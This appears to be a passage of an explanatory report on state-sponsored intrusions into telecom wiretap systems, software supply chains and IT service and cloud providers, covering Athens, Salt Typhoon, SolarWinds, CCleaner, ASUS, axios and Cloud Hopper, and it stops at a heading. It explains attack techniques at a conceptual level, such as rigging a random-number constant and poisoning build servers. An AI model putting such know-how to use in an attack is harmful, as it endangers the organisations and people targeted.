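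Prosecutors described the database, the account tool and the cookie code as trade secrets, and charged the officers and Belan with economic espionage. But a rival could not have rebuilt Yahoo Mail from them, and the conspirators allegedly used them to find and open accounts. The cookie code is also the closest thing in the public record to a case of intruders using stolen source code to break in. Baratov pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. But his part concerned accounts outside Yahoo, and the other three have not stood trial, so no court has tested the allegations about the forged cookies.

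## What did they get from wiretap and surveillance systems?

Phone companies have to be able to tap customers' calls when a court orders it, and intruders have used these wiretap systems to spy. In Athens in 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In the campaign known as Salt Typhoon, Chinese hackers took the call records of many Americans, and the calls or texts of probably fewer than 100. It is less clear what intruders have learned about the authorities' surveillance targets.

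### How a phone company taps a call

A wiretap normally starts with a court order. A phone company employee enters the target's number into a management program, which passes it to the switches, the computers that connect calls. Whenever the target makes or receives a call, the switch connects it and also sends a copy to the police or intelligence agency. The target hears nothing unusual. The program logs each tap, so the company can later check that each one had a court order.

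Some orders don't cover what is said on a call. American investigators can ask a court for a "pen register", which lists the numbers a person calls, or a "trap and trace", which lists the numbers that call that person. Phone companies also keep records of all their customers' calls and rough locations, mostly for billing.

At an internet company, the legal department receives the surveillance order, and staff copy the user's messages for the authorities. They also keep a record of the order, including the account it covers and the agency that requested it. The user often doesn't know, because courts can require the company to keep the order secret.

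An intruder may want conversations, call records or the list of people under surveillance. Conversations are the most revealing, but somebody has to listen to them. Call records are easier to search, and can show where a minister spends the night or which official has been phoning a journalist. A foreign intelligence service could use even a short list of targets to decide which of its agents to bring home or stop contacting.

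### The taps in Athens

*The Athens Affair*, by the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), is the most detailed technical account of the Greek case. Vodafone Greece's Ericsson switches came with software for copying calls, but the company had not bought the accompanying management program, so it had no log that might reveal an unexpected tap. The intruders wrote a program that turned on the copying function directly and kept its own hidden list of numbers to tap. It sent the copied calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones, where the intruders presumably recorded them.

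The taps began around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, some activists and an employee of the US embassy. In January 2005 the intruders updated their program and accidentally stopped some customers' text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated and found the program in March. Vodafone removed it within days, which warned the intruders before the police could trace the 14 phones.

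Later evidence points to the United States. Greek investigators linked some of the phones to the American embassy, and in February 2015 the authorities issued an arrest warrant for a CIA officer who had worked there. That September the journalist James Bamford reported in The Intercept that the NSA had installed the taps with the Greek government's consent, to help protect the Olympics, then kept them running without permission. This would explain the timing, but Bamford's source was an unnamed former intelligence official, and nobody is publicly known to have stood trial. Whoever was responsible evidently wanted to listen to the Greek government, since Olympic security gave no reason to tap the foreign minister.

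### Surveillance orders at Google and Microsoft

The Washington Post, citing unnamed current and former US officials, reported in May 2013 that the Operation Aurora intruders had reached a Google database with years of information about US surveillance orders. The officials thought the intruders had wanted to identify Chinese agents under US surveillance, but it was unclear how much the intruders had learned. Google declined to comment.

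A month earlier, a Microsoft executive, Dave Aucsmith, had told a conference near Washington that intruders at his company had looked for accounts covered by wiretap orders. He called this brilliant counter-intelligence, because breaking into a company that has received an order is presumably easier than breaking into the FBI. He later said he had not meant to cite any specific Microsoft finding about motives or attacks, so his remarks are weak evidence of a breach there.

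The Google report is stronger because several officials supported it, and the motive is plausible. But no published document confirms it. The intruders probably reached the database, but there is no public evidence that they copied it or that China withdrew an agent as a result.

### GCHQ and roaming phones

An intruder can also reach phone traffic without touching the intercept equipment. Belgacom, Belgium's largest phone company, owned BICS, which carried data for phones used abroad. In September 2013 Der Spiegel reported, from Edward Snowden's documents, that the British agency GCHQ had broken into Belgacom. In November it added that GCHQ had sent the company's engineers to fake LinkedIn pages that infected their computers. GCHQ wanted to reach BICS's central routers to intercept the smartphones of chosen targets as they travelled.

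The Intercept reported in 2014 that GCHQ considered the operation a success and had gone deep into Belgacom's network. Belgacom said it had no indication that customers or their data were affected. The published documents do not show whose phones, if any, GCHQ intercepted. In 2018 Belgian newspapers reported that a federal prosecutor's investigation had also traced the intrusion to GCHQ, although Britain had refused to cooperate.

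### What Salt Typhoon took

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a group of Chinese hackers who broke into phone and internet companies in the United States and dozens of other countries. By 27 December 2024 the White House had counted nine American victims. It found the ninth, which it did not name, after telling companies what to look for, according to The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*.

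US officials have alleged that the targets included Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised* adds Charter, Comcast, Consolidated Communications, Windstream and the data-centre company Digital Realty. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds the satellite company Viasat. Together, these lists name more than nine companies, so the companies can't all be among the nine counted by the White House.

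In November 2024, the FBI and CISA made the firmest public statement about the thefts. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied "certain information" that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

The hackers took far more call records than conversations. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that most of the people in the records were probably in the Washington area. *Chinese hacking campaign hit a 9th U.S. telecom firm, White House says* (Tucker, 2024) reports that officials thought the hackers wanted to identify the phones' owners and then listen to those of interest as government targets. The records were therefore at least partly a way to choose whom to tap.

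Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House, said the hackers had obtained the communications of "probably less than 100" people, California Insider reported. She had earlier said they recorded calls of very senior political figures, according to The Jerusalem Post. News organisations reported that the hackers targeted phones used by Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff. The FBI has not publicly identified any victims.

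Neuberger also said that the hackers were able to "geolocate millions of individuals, to record phone calls at will", as quoted in Pakistan Today's *US adds 9th telcom to list of companies hacked*. This describes what the hackers could have done with their access. Officials have not said that the hackers located millions of people, and only a tiny fraction of that number are known to have had their calls intercepted.

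### Did Salt Typhoon get the list of targets?

The third item in the November statement is the hardest to interpret. Information "subject to" a court order could mean the names of people under surveillance, or the call data that a phone company had collected on them. Either could help a foreign intelligence service, but only the names would directly reveal whom the Americans were watching.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, includes the systems that carriers use for court-ordered surveillance in its list of what the hackers obtained. It adds that the FBI declined to say whether the hackers had accessed classified material. According to Fortune (2024), Neuberger said the government did not believe the hackers had compromised any classified communications. They may still have accessed other classified material, because a wiretap order can be classified even when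 the suspect's phone calls are not.

Counter-intelligence was probably not the main purpose. An FBI official said the intercept systems were one of several targets, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). It is unclear whether the hackers used these systems to record politicians' calls, as the intruders in Athens did. Nextgov/FCW has since written that access to the systems let them target those calls, but the US government has not published a technical explanation. The hackers also controlled routers, which can be set to copy passing traffic.

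### The 2025 joint advisory

In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries gave a fuller account in NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). It covers Chinese activity since at least 2021 that only partly overlaps with what security firms call Salt Typhoon, so some details may not apply to the American phone companies. The agencies linked the activity to at least three Chinese companies, which they said supplied China's military and Ministry of State Security.

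According to the advisory, the hackers mostly entered through known flaws in routers and other network equipment, for which fixes already existed. The agencies had not seen them use zero-days. Once inside a router, the hackers could record network administrators' login traffic and extract passwords from it. They used the passwords to enter more routers, or crossed over connections into other companies' networks. The Record reports that a single administrator's account at one American phone company gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

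The advisory lists the data that the hackers might target at a phone or internet company: subscriber details, users' messages and other content, customer records, network diagrams, equipment settings, lists of suppliers, and passwords. A rival could learn something from the diagrams and settings, but they would be more useful to someone trying to move around inside the network. The agencies concluded that the stolen data, along with data from similar thefts from hotels and transport companies, could help Chinese intelligence identify and track people's communications and movements around the world.

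The advisory is relevant to a dispute about whether the United States could have prevented the thefts. In June 2022 a report for CISA warned that outsiders could easily compromise American phone networks from abroad. CISA kept it secret for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. One weakness the report identified was SS7, an old system that phone networks use to exchange information about calls and roaming customers. But *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) cites a former official who said the hackers used SS7 only for some early reconnaissance, and a second who agreed that they had not got in through it. Fixing SS7 would therefore not have kept them out, although a general requirement to update routers might have.

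### Are the hackers gone?

In early December 2024 the FBI and CISA said the hackers were still in some of the networks. By the end of the month AT&T said it saw no sign of them in its networks, and Verizon said it had contained the intrusion. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked for proof, both companies pointed to reviews by Mandiant. They refused to show her the reviews and stopped Mandiant from releasing them, according to Cantwell's letter in Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026). The companies' claims may well be true, but outsiders can't verify them without the reviews.

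T-Mobile says that after months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues found a compromised system at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut its cable. SC Media says the company largely avoided a wider breach because it detected the hackers early.

Other companies might not be able to establish what the hackers took, even with a thorough search. Neuberger said the full extent might never be known, because the hackers had erased their tracks and the companies had kept poor logs. According to the joint advisory, such hackers often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them, and removing them only partially may do no more than alert them.

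The group, or hackers whom officials associate with it, has also targeted organizations other than phone companies. In 2025 it emerged that Salt Typhoon had spent almost a year in a US state's National Guard network. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that the group had broken into the email accounts of staff on several US House committees, including those on China and intelligence. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* cites a person familiar with the matter who could not say whether the hackers had read the messages. China denied the accusation, as it has denied the phone company intrusions.

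In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned phone companies still had equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States despite earlier restrictions. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that one of their networks appeared on routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon. This warrants a closer look, but internet traffic crosses many companies' networks, so the route does not show that the company helped the hackers or knew about them.

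### The breach of an FBI surveillance system

The strongest recent evidence that intruders obtained surveillance targets' details comes from a breach at the FBI. On 17 February 2026, the bureau began investigating abnormal activity in an unclassified system that stores the results of pen registers and trap-and-trace orders. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the intruders had exposed targets' phone numbers. The system also held personal information about people under investigation, according to a notice to Congress reported in Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026).

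The FBI confirmed the breach and called it a "major incident". It said the intruders got in through a third party, which *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) describes as a commercial internet provider. CNN had earlier reported, citing an anonymous source, that the breach affected systems for managing wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants. The FBI has not confirmed that. The public accounts don't establish whether the intruders copied the phone numbers or only had access to them.

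The attribution is also uncertain. The Wall Street Journal reported that investigators suspected China, but Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm it, and the suggestion that Salt Typhoon was responsible seems to be based on this target's resemblance to its earlier ones. If a foreign intelligence service did copy the numbers, it could tell whether the FBI was watching its agents without the matching names, because it would recognise the agents' numbers.

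## How were software updates used to reach customers?

Many programs update themselves by fetching a new version from the maker, checking its signature and installing it, often without anyone's approval. An intruder who changes the update can therefore run code inside organisations that would be very hard to break into directly.

State intruders have tampered with products in this way since at least 2012. Those who wanted intelligence usually sent the tampered program to thousands or millions of computers, then continued the intrusion on very few of them. (The NotPetya malware of 2017 also spread through an update, but its makers wanted to cause damage.) In March 2026, intruders who apparently wanted money instead gave every computer the full malware at once.

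### From source code to download

A build server compiles the source code into machine instructions, then the company signs the result and puts it on a download server. Most products also contain dependencies, which are components that other people wrote. Intruders have changed products at each of these points.

The intruders appear to have changed the source code itself at Juniper, an American maker of network equipment. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls. One change let anyone who knew a hidden password log in to a firewall as its administrator. An earlier change, from 2012, let the intruders decrypt VPN traffic, the encrypted traffic between a company's offices.

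The 2012 change replaced a single constant. A VPN makes its keys from random numbers, and ScreenOS produced these with a formula that used the constant. Whoever picks the constant can keep a secret number related to it. With that secret and a short stretch of the formula's output, which VPNs send unencrypted, they can calculate the next numbers and work out the key. Juniper had meant to scramble the output with a second formula, but a programming mistake kept it from running. The first formula came from the NSA, and many cryptographers suspected the agency of holding such a secret for the constant in the standard version. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing an internal document and people involved in Juniper's investigation, that a group linked to the Chinese government had made the changes.

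Intruders at SolarWinds, the Texas company that makes the network-management program Orion, tampered with the program during compilation and left the programmers' own files unchanged. CrowdStrike found that while Orion was compiling, malware on the build server replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original afterwards.

CCleaner is a free program that deletes unneeded files. The antivirus company Avast bought its British maker, Piriform, in July 2017. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) reports that the malware reached Piriform's build server between 11 March and 4 July, before the purchase. Cisco Talos (2017), the research group of the equipment maker Cisco, found that the tampered program had a valid signature and came from the normal download servers.

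The point of entry is less certain for NetSarang, which makes software for managing servers. Every NetSarang update had to carry the company's signature. Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation* says the intruders either signed the malicious update themselves in July 2017 or planted their code before NetSarang compiled the program, in which case they wouldn't have needed to steal the signing key.

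The breach of ASUS, the Taiwanese computer maker, is the clearest example of tampering at the signing step. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) describes malicious versions of the ASUS updater that carried genuine ASUS signatures and were hosted on official ASUS servers between June and November 2018. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky told the news site Motherboard that the intruders had altered an updater from 2015 and signed it with a newer certificate. He thought they could probably reach the server that signed ASUS programs but not the one that compiled them.

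Intruders broke into the company that hosted the website of Notepad++, a free text editor, and sent some users who asked for an update to a malicious server. They did not need to alter the editor itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Notepad++ Update Hijacking Linked to Hosting Provider Compromise* explains that older versions did not check updates strictly enough to detect this. Schneier (2026), in *Backdoor in Notepad++*, relays the hosting company's findings that the intruders specifically sought the Notepad++ address and lost control of the server on 2 September 2025. But they kept passwords that let them redirect updates until 2 December.

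Intruders also reached customers through a dependency, a component that other software relies on. Axios (unrelated to the news site) is a free component that JavaScript programs use to exchange data with web services. Programmers' tools download it from npm, a public library of such components. On 31 March 2026, intruders took over the npm account of axios's lead maintainer and published two malicious versions. According to TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), they left axios's working code unchanged and added a dependency that it never used. That dependency served only to make npm run an installation script that downloaded malware for Windows, Mac or Linux.

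Intruders can also use one tampered program to tamper with another. Intruders whom Mandiant linked to North Korea planted malware in X_TRADER, a financial trading program. An employee of 3CX, which makes software for office phone calls, installed it on a personal computer. The intruders then stole the employee's 3CX password and worked their way to the build servers for 3CX's Windows and Mac programs. Mandiant said in April 2023 that it had never before seen one software supply chain attack lead to another.

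### How many were exposed, and how many chosen?

| Product and year of disclosure | Where intruders changed it | Exposed | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper ScreenOS, 2015 | Source code | Unknown number of firewalls | Unknown |
| NetSarang, 2017 | Before compiling, or at signing | Hundreds of companies | One known, in Hong Kong |
| CCleaner, 2017 | Build server | About 2.27 million installations | 40 computers |
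| ASUS updater, 2019 | Signing | 500,000 to over a million computers | More than 600 network addresses |
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | Build server | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 companies and nine US agencies |
| 3CX, 2023 | Build server | Unknown share of 600,000 customers | Fewer than ten computers seen |
| Notepad++, 2025–2026 | Update address | Unknown | About a dozen computers seen |
| Axios, 2026 | Maintainer's account | Perhaps up to 3 million downloads | No selection at release |

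Dividing CCleaner's 2.27 million installations by 40 gives one computer in about 57,000. But not every installation contacted the intruders. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* reports that 1,646,536 computers did, which changes the ratio to one in about 41,000. This is the best count for any of these cases because Avast, with help from American law enforcement, recovered the intruders' own database, which was missing only about 40 hours of records.

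SolarWinds told investors that up to 18,000 customers had installed the tampered version of its Orion software. In February 2021 the White House said the intruders had broken into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, which together equal about 0.6 per cent of 18,000. The true share may be lower, because a senior CISA official had said in January that around 30 per cent of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. If the same was true of these 109 victims, the share falls to about 0.4 per cent.

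The CCleaner figures count computers, many of them in people's homes, while the SolarWinds figures count organisations that had bought a network-management program. The difference between the figures therefore does not show that the CCleaner intruders were hundreds of times more selective. The 40 CCleaner computers belonged to only 12 companies, and nobody has published how many companies had the tampered version.

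The ASUS figures are rougher. Kaspersky knew of more than 57,000 of its customers who had installed the malicious updater and thought the total might exceed a million. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) puts it at around 500,000. The malware carried a list of MAC addresses, which identify network adapters, and took further action only on computers with a listed address. Depending on the estimates used, the intruders targeted from one in 760 to one in 1,700 of the computers that installed the updater. But the list doesn't give an exact count of targeted computers, because a laptop often has two adapters and, according to Kaspersky's *ShadowHammer*, at least one listed address belonged to a virtual adapter and was shared by all its users.

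Little is known about which Juniper customers the intruders targeted. The security firm Rapid7 found about 26,000 NetScreen firewalls that accepted remote logins over the internet, but did not know how many ran the altered versions. The intruders could decrypt recorded VPN traffic without sending anything to the customer, so customers may have no record of who was targeted.

### How intruders made their choice

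The first malware in CCleaner sent back the computer's name and network, the programs installed on it and those currently running. Cisco Talos found that the intruders' server compared these details with lists of companies, internet addresses and individual computers. If any matched, the server sent the computer a second tool that could download further malware. The intruders edited the lists during the operation, and apparently deleted Chunghwa Telecom and NEC after delivering the tool to them.

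The intruders screened SolarWinds' customers in a similar way. The malware waited up to two weeks, then sent them the name of the customer's network, hidden in an ordinary-looking request for an internet address. Their reply could either open a connection for more tools or shut the malware down permanently.

The ASUS intruders must have known their targets' MAC addresses beforehand. An outsider normally can't see a computer's MAC address over the internet, so the intruders had probably been inside the targets' networks, been close enough to pick up their Wi-Fi signals, or obtained a list from an earlier theft. The CCleaner malware had collected MAC addresses that could have served as such a list, but nobody has shown that the ASUS intruders used them.

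Choosing so few targets lowers the risk that someone will find and analyze the later tools. It also hides who the targets are, because a tampered update reaches everyone, while a deceptive email reveals whom its sender wanted to reach. Mandiant saw one of the listed MAC addresses on a computer at a telecom company but could say little more about whom the ASUS intruders were targeting.

### The companies on CCleaner's list

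iTnews' *Avast-spread CCleaner malware targeted tech companies* counts 23 technology companies on the target list that Talos found, including Microsoft, Google, Cisco, Samsung, Intel, Sony, VMware, Vodafone and the router maker Linksys. Security Boulevard's *40 Enterprise Computers Infected with Second-Stage CCleaner Malware* (2017) adds HTC, Epson, Akamai, D-Link and the phone company O2. Many of them never received the second tool. The 40 computers that did were at these companies:

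| Company | Computers |
|---|---|
| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) | 13 |
| NEC (Japan) | 10 |
| Samsung | 5 |
| ASUS, Fujitsu, Sony | 2 each |
| Intel, VMware, O2, Singtel, InfoView2u (surveillance cameras), Gauselmann (gambling machines) | 1 each |

Talos thought the list suggested "a very focused actor after valuable intellectual property", and Samsung, Intel and Sony do have designs worth stealing. The intruders' database also contained computers on government networks and at organisations with "bank" in their domain names. None of those was among the 40, although an ordinary criminal would probably have started with the banks.

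However, 15 of the 40 computers were at phone companies, which mostly buy their equipment and have few designs to steal. Intruders have repeatedly broken into phone companies for customers' call records. Cisco, D-Link and Linksys make routers, so a flaw or a planted change in their products could open other networks, and Akamai delivers web pages for thousands of other companies. Avast also saw in the database that the intruders were looking at internet providers, hosting companies and web address registrars, some of which could have led to more tampered software. The intruders may have wanted designs from Samsung or Intel, but the hope of reaching other people's networks explains more of the list.

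The CCleaner attack may have led to the one on ASUS, whose own updater began to deliver malware nine months after the CCleaner attack became public. Raiu told Motherboard that the intruders might have first entered through the two infected ASUS computers.

Nobody knows what the intruders would have done next at the 12 companies. Avast found no third tool on any customer's computer, but guessed that it would have been ShadowPad, a program for controlling computers remotely, because the intruders had installed ShadowPad at Piriform. Avast also warned that receiving the second tool did not mean that a company's network had been breached.

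The attribution to China is probable but not certain. Kaspersky found that some of the code matched malware from a known Chinese group, and Talos confirmed the match but warned that it was not proof. The intruders had also set their server to Chinese time, but anyone could have chosen that setting. Avast found that their login times fitted a working day in time zones well to the west of China, and suggested that several people in different places might have shared the work. Mandiant saw similarities with APT41, the Chinese group accused of stealing game companies' signing keys, but did not have enough evidence to attribute this breach to the group. It did attribute the NetSarang breach and a later tool in the ASUS case to APT41.

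### Did they also take the makers' own code?

To plant malware in a program, intruders often have to reach the systems that hold its source code. The best evidence that they also copied the code comes from SolarWinds. In May 2021 the company told investors that the intruders had created and moved files that it believed contained source code for Orion and other products, but it could not determine what was in them. The intruders may have needed the code to plan their change, since the tampered file had to compile and work with the rest of the program. The same intruders later looked through Microsoft's code for passwords.

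At Piriform, the intruders installed ShadowPad on four computers in April 2017. They also installed a tool for stealing passwords. ShadowPad recorded what people typed, including in Visual Studio, a program for writing software. It would have captured bits of code, but Avast has not reported that the intruders copied the source code of CCleaner. CCleaner deletes old files, and a competitor could probably have written a similar program without stealing the code.

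Juniper's intruders must have understood ScreenOS well to know that changing one constant would expose its VPNs. That doesn't prove they had copied its source code, since researchers later found the same flaw by studying the compiled program. At ASUS, if Raiu was right about the old updater, the intruders didn't need any source code. The code of Notepad++ and axios is public, so intruders didn't need to steal it.

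Mandiant's observations of APT41 fit this pattern. It saw the group steal intellectual property, including a biotech company's clinical trial data, until 2015, but found no evidence of such theft between late 2015 and the publication of its report in 2019. The group's tampering with software began to increase in 2017. Mandiant concluded that the group had moved towards gathering intelligence and keeping access to networks. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including "Apt41" Actors, Charged* says the group's break-ins helped it steal source code and change software companies' code to reach their customers. The announcement doesn't say whether both happened at the same companies. Mandiant treats the theft of video game code as part of the group's work for profit, so the two accounts may describe different thefts.

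### Axios and the broad release

The poisoned versions of axios were available for about three hours, from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC, according to TechInformed. The two affected release lines normally have more than 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, or about 3.3 million in three hours if downloads are spread evenly. The number of infected computers was probably far lower, because many projects stay on a fixed older version and automatic build systems download the same component repeatedly. One system that fetched a poisoned version was part of OpenAI's process for signing its Mac programs.

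TrendAI detected the malware more than 100 times in 21 countries, at organisations in government, finance, technology, healthcare and other fields. These figures cover only what its own products could detect. The Google analyst Larsen notes in *UNC1069 and the Axios Supply Chain Attack* that there were also indirect victims, since many other packages depend on axios.

Google blamed the Axios npm attack on a North Korean group it calls UNC1069. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* lists the evidence, including an improved version of malware the group had used before and a connection through a VPN server it had also used. *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Amazon reached a similar conclusion with "medium confidence". Amazon also connected the group to earlier attacks on npm packages, including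 one that affected about 10 per cent of cloud environments within two hours. The companies use different names for the group but agree that it is North Korean and mainly wants money. John Hultquist of Google told The Hacker News (2026) that North Korean hackers had historically used such attacks to steal cryptocurrency.

That motive helps explain the broad release. A thief can spend cryptocurrency from anyone's wallet, so a developer at an unknown company may be as useful a target as one at Intel. The CCleaner intruders also began by infecting computers indiscriminately, but their first malware only gathered information and fetched the second tool. The axios malware let its operators control any computer that installed it, so they could look for something valuable afterwards.

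North Korean groups don't always work this way. After the 3CX attack, Kaspersky found the intruders' main tool on fewer than ten computers and saw that they were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. The intruders apparently wanted money too, but chose a few targets likely to have a lot of it.

The Notepad++ intruders were selective from the start, because they could choose whom to redirect before sending any malware. Kaspersky found about a dozen infected computers, including some at a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT provider in Vietnam. Security researchers blamed Lotus Blossom, a Chinese espionage group. Notepad++'s developer said in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that Chinese state involvement "would explain the highly selective targeting". Another government's interest in those organisations would also explain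 it, and the 3CX case shows that thieves can be selective too.

An automatic scanner flagged the first poisoned axios version after about six minutes. The tampered version of CCleaner circulated for about a month, the Notepad++ redirections continued for roughly six months, and SolarWinds' customers had the malware for up to nine months before anyone found it. Restraint probably helped the spies stay hidden. But axios was also easier to check, because anyone can inspect a new npm package as soon as it appears, while few people outside SolarWinds had reason to analyze an Orion update with a valid signature.

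## How were IT service and cloud providers used to reach customers?

A company that hires an outside firm to run its computers has to give that firm access to them. State intruders have used this access since at least 2014. With a provider's password or key, they can enter its customers' systems directly, without first tampering with a product as the SolarWinds intruders did. They are known to have taken mostly credentials from the providers themselves. The main exception is a Chinese campaign disclosed in 2025, whose operators apparently also wanted software makers' code.

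### The access a provider holds

Technicians at a managed service provider usually have administrator accounts on their customers' networks. They often log in to a computer at the provider, called a jump server, and connect from there to whichever customer needs help. An intruder with a technician's password can do the same, and the connection will look like ordinary IT support in the customer's logs.

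Many providers also install a remote management tool on every machine they look after and control those machines from one server. The Record describes a flaw in one such tool, N-central, that gave attackers full control of the server and therefore access to every computer it managed. In 2021 the criminal gang REvil broke into 60 direct customers of Kaseya, which makes a similar tool, and reached around 1,500 businesses through them.

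A cloud application can have standing permissions that work without any technician. Suppose a company wants an outside firm to back up its Microsoft 365 email and files. One of its administrators approves the backup application once, and from then on Microsoft's identity system lets the application read and write the data without anyone signing in. The application identifies itself with a secret held by its maker. The security firm Huntress, quoted in iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*, explained that one such credential works in every tenant that has approved the application. (A tenant is one customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud, with its own users, mail and files.)

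Two-step login doesn't stop an intruder who has stolen the secret an application uses to log in, because software can't answer a prompt on a phone. Companies can limit where their employees log in from, but Microsoft's similar controls for software don't cover applications that an outside firm offers to many customers, according to Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem*. The certificate stolen from Mimecast gave intruders access through this kind of application.

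### Cloud Hopper

In December 2018, US prosecutors unsealed charges against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two Chinese men they described as members of the hacking group APT10. The men allegedly worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also blamed APT10, with what it called the highest level of probability. China denied the accusation, and neither man has stood trial.

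According to the indictment, from about 2006 the group broke into more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies and took hundreds of gigabytes of data on subjects such as satellites, aviation and computer processors. From about 2014 it also targeted managed service providers, in the campaign that security firms call Cloud Hopper. Prosecutors did not say how much data the group took in Cloud Hopper.

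The intruders planted malware on a provider's computers, stole administrators' credentials, and used those credentials to log in to other machines at the provider and its clients. They packed the data they wanted into encrypted archives, then moved the archives through another computer, at the provider or at a different client, before sending them out. A client that checked its own traffic might therefore have seen only a transfer to its IT provider.

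Prosecutors said the group reached companies in at least 12 countries, in fields including banking, consumer electronics, medical equipment, biotechnology and mining. They accused it of seeking intellectual property and confidential business information, but did not say which designs, if any, it took from which client. Prosecutors had charged the officers in the Yahoo case with economic espionage, but they did not bring that charge against these two men.

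Reuters named HPE and IBM as victims that same month. In June 2019 it added Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC Technology. These eight companies were not all independent, because DXC was formed from Computer Sciences and HPE's services business, and Dimension Data belonged to the same Japanese group as NTT Data. But The Wall Street Journal later counted at least a dozen providers.

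The customers Reuters identified included the Swedish network-equipment maker Ericsson, the travel-booking company Sabre, the American naval shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls and the Swiss agrochemical company Syngenta. Ericsson, Huntington Ingalls and Syngenta had technology worth stealing. However, Huntington Ingalls was confident it had lost no data through HPE or DXC, and Sabre said the intruders had not obtained travellers' data. Reuters also found that some providers withheld information from clients for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, so some clients may never have known enough to check.

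The intruders seem to have been less interested in the providers' own technology. IBM said it had no evidence that they had compromised sensitive corporate data, and the indictment focuses on the credentials they stole. Cloud Hopper probably yielded intellectual property, but most of it would have belonged to the providers' customers.

### Russia's attempts on cloud resellers

Many companies buy their Microsoft licences from a reseller, which may also have permission to administer their accounts. In December 2020 CrowdStrike disclosed that, several months earlier, someone had tried to read its email using a reseller's account. The attempt failed because CrowdStrike did not use Microsoft's email service.

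In October 2021 Microsoft reported a much larger campaign by the Russian foreign intelligence group that later read its executives' mail. Since May the company had warned more than 140 resellers and other technology service providers that the group had targeted them, and it believed the group had broken into as many as 14. The intruders mostly guessed passwords and sent deceptive messages. Microsoft thought they wanted lasting access to many points in the technology supply chain so that Russia could watch people and organisations of interest, then or later.

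Microsoft did not say what the group took from the 14 companies or how many of their customers it reached. But firms that resell other companies' software have little technology of their own to steal, so the group's choice of victims supports Microsoft's view.

### Silk Typhoon and Commvault

Microsoft reported in March 2025 that Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, had begun to target remote management tools and cloud applications. The group used stolen keys and credentials to get into the systems of its victims' customers. Microsoft said the data the group collected there concerned Chinese interests, US government policy, and legal documents related to police investigations.

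In December 2024 the US Treasury told Congress that Chinese state hackers had obtained a key from BeyondTrust, which supplied software for giving Treasury staff remote technical support. The hackers used the key to get past the service's security, reach employees' workstations and read some unclassified documents. BeyondTrust found that 17 of its customers were affected. Bloomberg later reported, citing a Treasury document, that the hackers had reached more than 400 computers and taken more than 3,000 files, and that the department linked them to Silk Typhoon. Public reports mention no theft from BeyondTrust other than the key, although a rival would have been interested in the code for its product, which helps guard powerful accounts.

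Commvault, an American backup company, learned from Microsoft in February 2025 that a suspected state intruder was in its cloud systems. The intruder had exploited a zero-day in Commvault's software. The company said that a small number of customers were affected, that nobody had accessed the backups it stored, and that the intruder might have obtained some of the credentials its application used to enter customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. In May CISA warned that the activity might be part of a wider campaign against cloud applications with broad permissions. Neither Commvault nor CISA named a country. The intruder may have wanted the credentials to reach customers' current email and files, which would also have been easier to read than encrypted backups.

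### ConnectWise, October 2026

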